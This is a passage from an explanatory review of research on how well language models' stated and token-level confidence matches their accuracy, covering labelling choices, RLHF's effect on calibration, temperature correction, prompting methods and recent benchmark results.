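Lin and colleagues' example of 10 × 10, an easy question in a hard sub-task, is useful for comparing the three units of label. Suppose a model gets 10% of two-digit multiplications right overall, but gets 10 × 10 right in 29 of 30 attempts and 47 × 83 right in only one of 30. With these invented numbers, the three kinds of label would typically be as follows.

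| Unit of the label | 10 × 10 | 47 × 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 0 |
| Question, from 30 answers | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Sub-task, from 100 questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A model that repeated the sub-task label for 10 × 10 would have an expected Brier score of about 0.78 on that question, compared with 0.03 for the question label. On 47 × 83, the two labels score almost the same, at 0.04 and 0.03. The sub-task label scores much worse on questions whose success rates are far from the sub-task's average. Yet a model that stated 10% for every question in the sub-task would be as well calibrated on it as one that stated each question's own success rate.

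Single-answer labels are the noisiest of the three, but they let researchers cover more questions for the same effort. Mielke and colleagues graded one answer to each of 50,000 questions. If they had graded 30 answers per question, the same number of answers would have covered fewer than 1,700 questions.

Single-answer labels have another advantage when the model makes a mistake. If it answers 110 to 10 × 10, the single-answer label is 0, while the question label stays at 0.97 and the sub-task label at 0.10, because neither depends on the answer given. Of the three, only the single-answer label can train a predictor to lower its confidence when the answer to an easy question is wrong. Lin and colleagues used single-answer labels only for the indirect logit.

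### Models trained on preferences

None of the three studies trained a preference-tuned model to report its confidence. Preference fine-tuning trains a model further on human or AI judgments of which responses are better, and the assistants most people use are trained this way. The usual method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kadavath and colleagues list the omission of preference-tuned models among their limitations. They expected such models to be less well calibrated and thought some of their methods might not work as well on them.

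There is a simple reason to expect trouble. Pretraining, like ordinary fine-tuning, rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Now suppose instead that the model earns 1 point for a correct answer, and that answer A is correct with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always choosing A, so its probability for A no longer says anything about how often A is right.

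Kadavath and colleagues tested this briefly on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. They measured the probabilities it gave to lettered options in multiple-choice questions, and it looked badly miscalibrated. They then softened the probabilities by changing the temperature, a number T that controls how strongly a model favors its top choices. Raising the temperature from 1 to T replaces each probability p with

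p^(1/T), divided by the sum of these values over all the options.

Suppose a model gives one option 97% and each of three others 1%. At T = 2.5, raising each probability to the power 1/T = 0.4 turns 0.97 into 0.988 and 0.01 into 0.158. Dividing by the sum of the four results then gives about 68% for the top option and 11% for each of the others. The order of the options doesn't change, so the model still picks the same answer but with less confidence.

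The same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the RLHF model's calibration on three different sets of questions. RLHF therefore seems to have made the model's probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way, leaving much of the underlying information intact. Earlier work at Anthropic on gender bias supports this interpretation, since an RLHF model's bias score was very similar to that of an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

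Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a quick experiment and show the results only as curves. They warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. The experiment tested only choices among listed options, which the original models handled better than judging an option on its own. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely even after seeing five examples. The experiment did not test stated confidence or P(IK), so it leaves open whether a preference-tuned model could learn to report either.

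### Asking preference-tuned models for a number

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, simply prompted five assistants to state their confidence, without fine-tuning them. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA.

Most of these assistants did not reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that agreed with the most common answer as the model's probability. For stated confidence, they had the most success with prompts that asked for several guesses and a probability for each, and they kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from psychologists' finding that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table shows binned errors for the prompt that asked for four guesses.

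| Model | TriviaQA: sampled, stated | SciQ: sampled, stated | TruthfulQA: sampled, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.231 |

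Stated confidence had lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than half. Tian and colleagues' definition does not make clear whether they squared the gaps, so these figures can be compared with one another but may not be comparable with those from other papers.

Much of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence. Dividing probability among four guesses lowers the highest number, which helps an overconfident model even if it cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. On SciQ, going from one guess to four cut ChatGPT's binned error from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues also measured accuracy after dropping the least confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. By that measure, ChatGPT improved only from 0.744 to 0.763.

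They also corrected both signals with a fitted temperature before computing Brier scores, which removes much of the difference in level between them. GPT-4's stated confidence then scored almost the same as its sampled probabilities on TriviaQA (0.081 and 0.077) and SciQ (0.185 and 0.186). Its stated confidence still scored much better on TruthfulQA, at 0.245 against 0.362, but always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. Claude 1's stated confidence was clearly worse than its sampled probabilities on TriviaQA, at 0.176 against 0.117.

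The wording of the request also mattered. ChatGPT's binned error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave one guess and its confidence in the same reply, but 0.131 when the request for a confidence came in a second message. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help. Phrases such as "highly likely" worked about as well as numbers if the researchers first measured how often ChatGPT was right when it used each phrase. If they instead used the meanings that 123 people had given in a survey, the error on SciQ rose from 0.064 to 0.166, so ChatGPT did not use the phrases as people understand them.

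Tian and colleagues also compared Llama-2-70B before and after its preference training and found that the training generally made its token probabilities less calibrated, which agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' side experiment. But the stated confidences show that an assistant with distorted token probabilities can still give fairly well-calibrated numbers, at least for short factual questions. These results don't show how well such an assistant would respond to the kinds of training used in 2022. Later researchers tried those methods on newer models.

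### Stated confidence in recent assistants

The best-known public record of stated confidence comes from a test of expert-level questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs that uses the same measure, writes out as

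RMS error = √( Σ wₖ (accuracy of group k − average confidence of group k)² ),

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Two equal groups with gaps of 0 and 0.4 have a mean absolute error of 0.20 but an RMS error of 0.28, so these numbers run higher than the binned errors from 2022.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* was released, models answered less than 10% of its questions correctly, with calibration errors above 0.80. By August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the test had reached 25%, with an error of 0.50. On a version of Scale Labs' leaderboard that includes a September 2026 update, the top entry answers 55% correctly, with an error of 0.39. The second-place entry, at 47%, has the lowest error, 0.20. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry at 46%, has no published calibration error.

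Higher accuracy alone could explain much of this progress. A model that stated 94% confidence in every answer would have an error of 0.86 at 8% accuracy and 0.39 at 55% accuracy, and the current leader's error is also 0.39. The second entry must be doing something different, since a model that always stated the same confidence would match its score only if that confidence were about two-thirds.

The Brier score is always at least the square of the RMS error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for February 2026, in which GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and an RMS error of 0.49, so its Brier score was at least 0.49², or 0.24. Stating 31.6% confidence on every question would have given a better score of 0.22.

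These questions are unusually likely to make models look poorly calibrated, though. According to Scale Labs, reviewers would consider a contributor's question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. This filter favors questions on which models are confidently wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look poorly calibrated if someone kept only its failures, and newer models probably share many of the older ones' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, cited in the encyclopedia article, suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

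Some of the same models look much better on other questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about physical situations, calculations, exact words in books, and facts that a model should have no way of knowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. In the February list for Humanity's Last Exam, the same two models have calibration errors of 0.46 and 0.50.

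Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. The researchers also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer scored 0.105, nearly the same as the best models, but gave less accurate answers. Always stating a confidence equal to overall accuracy would have scored about 0.21 for the volunteer, whose reported accuracy was 70.5%, and about 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose accuracy was 82.7%. The volunteer's stated confidence therefore added considerably more information about which answers were right than that model's did.

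The benchmark has a weakness in its "unknowable" questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. High-performing models usually stated 25% confidence on these but were right far more often than that, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say this underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence in most uses.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit, found a large difference in the confidence stated by two more recent assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In the "clean" condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. When the evidence was buried, 118 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the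 scale. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one. A temperature correction like Kadavath and colleagues' could lower GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% to about 83%, but it could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all of them start with the same confidence.
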